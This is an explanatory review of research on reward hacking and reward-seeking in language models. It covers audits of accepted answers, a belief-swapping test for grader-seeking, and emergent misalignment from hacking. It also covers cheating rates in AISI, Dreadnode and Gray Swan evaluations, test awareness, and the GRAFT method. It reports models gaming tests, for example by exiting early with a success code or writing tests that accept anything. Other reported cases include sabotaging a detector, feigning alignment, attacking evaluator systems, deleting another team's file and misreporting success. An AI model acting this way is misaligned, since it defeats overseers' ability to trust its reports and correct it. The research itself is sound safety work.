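As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted answers to find out whether they are really correct. Their method uses the audits to estimate which change in the weights would make accepted errors less likely. It then removes the part of this change that would affect how often answers are accepted, and applies the rest alongside the usual update. Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so if the acceptance rate stays the same, any decrease in the probability of accepted errors is matched by an equal increase in the probability of accepted correct answers.

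In the digit task, this correction raised correctness to 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted answer and to 95.2% when they audited a random quarter, which reduced the audits per run from 293 to about 72. A simpler correction that did not protect acceptance reached similar levels (98.4% and 96.1%) but took longer.

The mathematical guarantee requires more than the experiment did. It assumes that the audits cover all the errors the model makes and that the correction remains strong enough throughout training. If audits are random and every accepted answer has some chance of being audited, the method can estimate the right correction on average. If a quarter of the answers are audited, each error found counts four times. If audits are very rare, each error found counts so much that a single update may go in the wrong direction.

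Audits were easy in this experiment because a program could work out all 12 digits, but a developer with such a program could have used it as the verifier. In practice, audits make sense when a better check exists but is too slow or expensive to run on every answer, such as a day of expert review or a laboratory experiment.

Even when nobody can do a task, the auditor has to be better than the verifier at recognising success. If both accept the same wrong answer, the audit won't catch the error and the correction won't remove it. If a random audit of 300 accepted answers finds no errors, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of accepted answers contain errors the auditor can recognise. Checking more answers wouldn't reveal how many contain errors it can't recognise.

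Developers can make some audits reliable by choosing cases where the correct answer can be determined, as Clymer proposed for research agents. For example, they can compare a new algorithm with an exhaustive search on small inputs. But an algorithm that is right on every small input may still fail on the large ones it is usually needed for.

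## What training on scores teaches a model about its graders

An audit can show whether an answer is right, but not why the model gave it. The robot that held its hand in front of an object was only repeating movements that graders had approved. A language model is trained on text about training, graders and software tests, so it may also form beliefs about what a grader wants and act on those beliefs.

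### Habits and reward-seeking

Reward-seeking means choosing actions based on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Suppose training rewarded a coding model for handling errors gracefully, and the model now does so in every program. It may do this out of habit, regardless of what anyone wants, or because it believes users want it. If it is reward-seeking, it does this because it expects a grader to reward it.

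As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, all three models write the same code and get the same score, so the score can't be used to choose between them. They behave differently only when the grader rewards something the developers don't intend. For example, if the models learn that the grader now gives higher scores to programs that stop at the first error, only the reward-seeker starts writing programs that way.

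Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking. A model that has learned to skip difficult tests may do so out of habit, without any idea of a grader. A reward-seeker with a perfect grader may never hack, but nobody can rely on its good behaviour once the grader makes mistakes or is absent. Training a reward-seeker against a misbehaviour may teach it only what the grader checks.

A model sometimes reveals its motive by writing about the grader in its reasoning, but it can also act on beliefs it doesn't mention. During the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports this finding and develops a test that doesn't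 depend on what the model writes.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and published the method in July 2026. It changes a model's beliefs about the grader and measures whether the model's behaviour follows:

1. Pick two alternatives with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks around text in a Python program.
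2. Have a language model write about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and memos, from an imaginary world where OpenAI's grader prefers single quotes. Have it write as many again in which another party, such as users, prefers double quotes.
3. Train one copy of the model to predict the text of all these documents.
4. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
5. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses single quotes.

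The documents describe what each party likes but never how an AI system behaves, so the model can't just imitate them. If the first copy uses single quotes in 70% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users' preferences would show a gap in the opposite direction, and one that wrote from habit would show none.

A feature that already appears in nearly every program can't become much more common. Højmark and colleagues therefore also express the gap in log-odds. If R₁ and R₂ are the two rates, it is

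Δ = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂)).

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but models may recognise this as a test. In one such trial, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and submitted the style that users preferred.

An earlier version of the method described only one party's preference, and it failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required a certain style, reasoned that the leadership must want to comply, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that serves users might infer that users like whatever the grader likes. Giving the two parties opposing preferences rules out this explanation.

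To check the final version of the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the gap always favoured the party the copy had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the gap for the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The original model's gap had favoured the grader more, so the method still detected the direction of the change. This suggests that how the gap changes from one version of a model to another is more reliable than the size of a single gap.

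### How the gap changed during training

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, from the training of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. This run was meant to build capability and included no safety training, so the checkpoints are not the model the public used. For each checkpoint, the researchers trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and both directions.

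The gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, on average across 14 sets of programming tasks, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gaps between pairs without the grader changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to anyone's preferences. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, but results were mixed on two other sets that the researchers examined closely.

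The promise task also tested honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and completing the job. One copy of the model had read that the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had read the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finished tasks | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
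|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had read any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finished tasks did not make it less honest. The opposite belief made it far more honest, even though the same documents claimed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The early checkpoint became more honest under both beliefs, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

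Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with RLVR on programming tasks until they altered the test files instead of solving the problems. On one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned altering test files, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to do that.

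The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The researchers considered other explanations, such as later checkpoints learning the documents better or reasoning for longer, and found none that accounted for the change. But they had to revise the documents and the training many times before the method worked reliably. If the method showed no gap in a new model, that could be because the model doesn't seek reward or because the documents were poor.

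The method also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding further modification. It doesn't identify which part of training caused the change, either. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### From reward hacking to wider misbehaviour

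If hacking teaches a model something general, the model may also misbehave where there are no tests to cheat on. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published in November 2025. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating was possible. One trick was to end the program early with a code that signals success, so the system recorded a pass without running the tests.

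At the point in training when the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave worse on tests of other kinds of misconduct, which nobody had rewarded. When asked to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of runs. When asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its answers about how to appear better aligned with its developers than it was. It also cooperated with people who had harmful plans.

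Three measures weakened this spread:

- **Preventing the cheating.** A model that never learned to hack did not develop the wider misbehaviour.
- **More varied safety training.** Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Training on a wider range of situations helped more.
- **Permission to cheat.** The researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. It still cheated on more than 99% of tasks, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

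A likely explanation for the last result is that a model which cheats against its developers' wishes learns to act against those wishes in general, while a model with permission to cheat learns only to cheat. In Højmark and colleagues' terms, permission narrows the gap between what the developers intend and what the training rewards. Højmark and colleagues warn that inoculation is only a partial remedy, and cite a 2026 study of misbehaviour that stays hidden until a particular context triggers it.

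MacDiarmid and colleagues supplied the tricks and chose tasks where the tricks worked. Their study is therefore good evidence that reward hacking can lead to other misbehaviour, but not that it usually does in ordinary training.

### How often models cheat

Models also cheat when nobody has set out to teach them to. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often this happens. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tasks in which a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters, under rules that specify what it may attack and how. Another language model read the record of each run and marked any action that broke the rules or went outside the task, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the software that ran the test.

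*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AISI tested five models, which tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. One task was impossible because of a set-up mistake. A model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, and failed only because AISI had secured them well.

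Asking the models about their conduct was not a reliable check, because they did not always admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

Cheating rates were higher in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode. It ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the standard instructions, 37.1% of the successful runs involved cheating, so the average success rate fell from 41.5% to 26.1% after the audit. The strictest instructions listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure. They reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some models cheated more when told not to.

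Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, measured cheating in more ordinary work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports for each of 20 models the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage shared by several teams. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

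The table combines rates from Gray Swan's page with others that appear in Faisal's article and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
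| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have the seven lowest cheating rates and are also among the most capable. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. If so, developers may be able to make cheating rare without making their models weaker.

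### Test awareness

A low cheating rate is less reassuring if the model behaves better because it has recognised a test. The LessWrong contributor peralice tested this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), using a task built to tempt models into cheating. In some runs, the prompt began with the sentence: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without this sentence and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

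The sentence doesn't forbid anything. Fable 5.2 may behave better when it believes somebody is measuring its conduct, which would be reward-seeking if it acts on what it thinks the evaluator rewards. Or the model may have taken the sentence as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome and complied, as OpenAI's Astra did when Hoang reworded the chess prompt. Højmark's team set opposing preferences against each other to separate explanations like these, but this experiment didn't. It also used only one task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

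Under either explanation, tests may underestimate cheating in real work. Suppose a model cheats in 34% of runs when it doesn't recognise a test and in 7% when it does. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, the measured rate is

0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34% ≈ 9.7%,

less than a third of the rate to expect when the model is not in a test and doesn't suspect one.

Cheating rates also vary between tests. Gray Swan measured the same rate for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, but on a benchmark that peralice helped to build, Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs and Fable 5.2 in about 10%. At first, some of the Fable 5.2 runs marked as cheating looked like grader errors. Closer inspection showed that the model had misreported the numbers its code used, which hid a real difference in what the code did.

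cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's own data on a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its audit transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it took the situation for a test and that this shaped one of its choices. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. But Anthropic reported little about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't correct the results for it.

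The ranking of developers may not carry over to other kinds of misconduct either. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The tests ran without the safeguards that normally block such attacks, and they did not include GPT-6.2 Astra, the later model that did best in Gray Swan's ranking.

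Records of real work avoid some of the difficulties of artificial tests. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 sessions of people using coding agents. An agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the set. These figures include only misconduct that the reviewer could recognise, and the severe cases are not directly comparable with the cheating in the other studies.

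### Confining hacks to removable parameters

Penalising the hacks that a monitor catches during training can teach a model to use hacks the monitor misses. In one experiment from *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a small model answers questions such as what colour a banana is. The flawed reward gives 1 point for a correct answer and an extra 0.1 for each use of words such as "actually" or "indeed". The monitor flags "actually" but not "indeed". When flagged answers were penalised, the model learned to write "indeed" consistently.

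Their remedy, GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor to decide which parts of the model may learn from an attempt. As Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, they did the work in MATS, a research training programme. One co-author works at Anthropic. The method has five steps:

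1. Add two groups of new neurons to every layer of the model, called "retain" and "forget", and freeze the original parameters.
2. Let the model attempt tasks with both groups switched on, and score the attempts as usual.
3. If the monitor doesn't flag an attempt, let it update both groups. If the monitor flags it, let it update only the forget group, with twice the usual strength.
4. Alongside this, train the retain group by itself on other tasks that offer no opportunity to hack. Ward and colleagues call these the anchor environment.
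5. After training, delete the forget group.

The retain group receives the GRPO updates from unflagged and anchor attempts, and the forget group receives the updates from unflagged attempts plus twice the updates from flagged attempts.

GRAFT also changes the baseline to the average score of the unflagged attempts. Suppose a group of eight attempts contains two honest successes, two failures and four flagged hacks, and that successes and hacks score 1 while failures score 0. The usual baseline, the average of all eight, is 0.75, which gives each success an advantage of +0.58 and each failure −1.73. The retain group learns only from these four attempts, and their advantages add up to −2.3, so the hacks would distort its updates even though it never learns from them directly. With GRAFT's baseline of 0.5, the advantages are +1.15 and −1.15, and add up to zero.

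The monitor's verdict does not affect the reward, so training gives the model no reason to prefer hacks that the monitor misses. But undetected hacks still update both groups, and Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why deleting the forget group might remove these too:

- A model that already earns full reward from detected hacks gains little by discovering others, so fewer undetected hacks occur.
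- The forget group may already make undetected hacks likely. Another such hack then causes only a small update, because an update is smaller when the model already expected to act that way.
- The forget group may contain features that are useful for hacking, so an undetected hack strengthens those features instead of creating new ones in the retain group.

The evidence for the second and third explanations is limited. The first can't explain every result, because in some experiments the model kept producing undetected hacks throughout training.

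The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. The model writes both a solution and a program that tests it, and gets full reward if the program accepts the solution. It can therefore cheat by writing a test that accepts anything, by removing the rule that each number may appear only once, or by replacing the puzzle with an easier one. The monitor recognised only the first of these hacks.

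Without any countermeasure, the model wrote worthless tests in most attempts. With a penalty, it stopped writing them but removed the rule in about 26% of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought this model honest. With GRAFT, the model used the detectable hack in up to 38% of attempts while both groups were on. After the researchers deleted the forget group, hacking of all kinds fell almost to zero. On puzzles that offered no way to cheat, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

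The routing of updates mattered. When the researchers added and deleted the same neurons but let every attempt update both groups, the model still hacked in about 22% of attempts.

Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-135M, a much smaller model, in six simple environments like the one with the banana. GRAFT reduced hacking more than any other method they tried and still improved performance on the intended tasks. Here they penalised hacks that the monitor flagged during the anchor step, so the retain group had some exposure to the monitor's output.

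The researchers also trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to imitate recorded work by other AI agents, so it learned from demonstrations rather than scores. Half of the recordings contained reward hacking, and the researchers labelled a fifth of those. When a prompt told the trained model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 tasks, compared with roughly 30% for a model trained only on honest recordings. Without that prompt, most methods led to little hacking, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. Each method had only one training run.

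GRAFT can fail in several ways. If the model comes to produce only hacks, it has no honest attempts to learn from. More generally, when a learner chooses its own attempts, training can reinforce only what it tries. Useful skills can also end up in the forget group, and deleting the group removes them too. And if what the group learns from detected hacks has little in common with undetected hacks, deleting it won't remove the undetected ones.

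Anchor tasks without hacks may also be hard to find. Leaving out the anchor step made no significant difference on the number puzzle, but it reduced performance on the intended task almost to zero in two of the six simple environments. The monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments followed simple rules with blind spots that the researchers had chosen. A developer would probably use a language model as the monitor, and its mistakes would be harder to predict.
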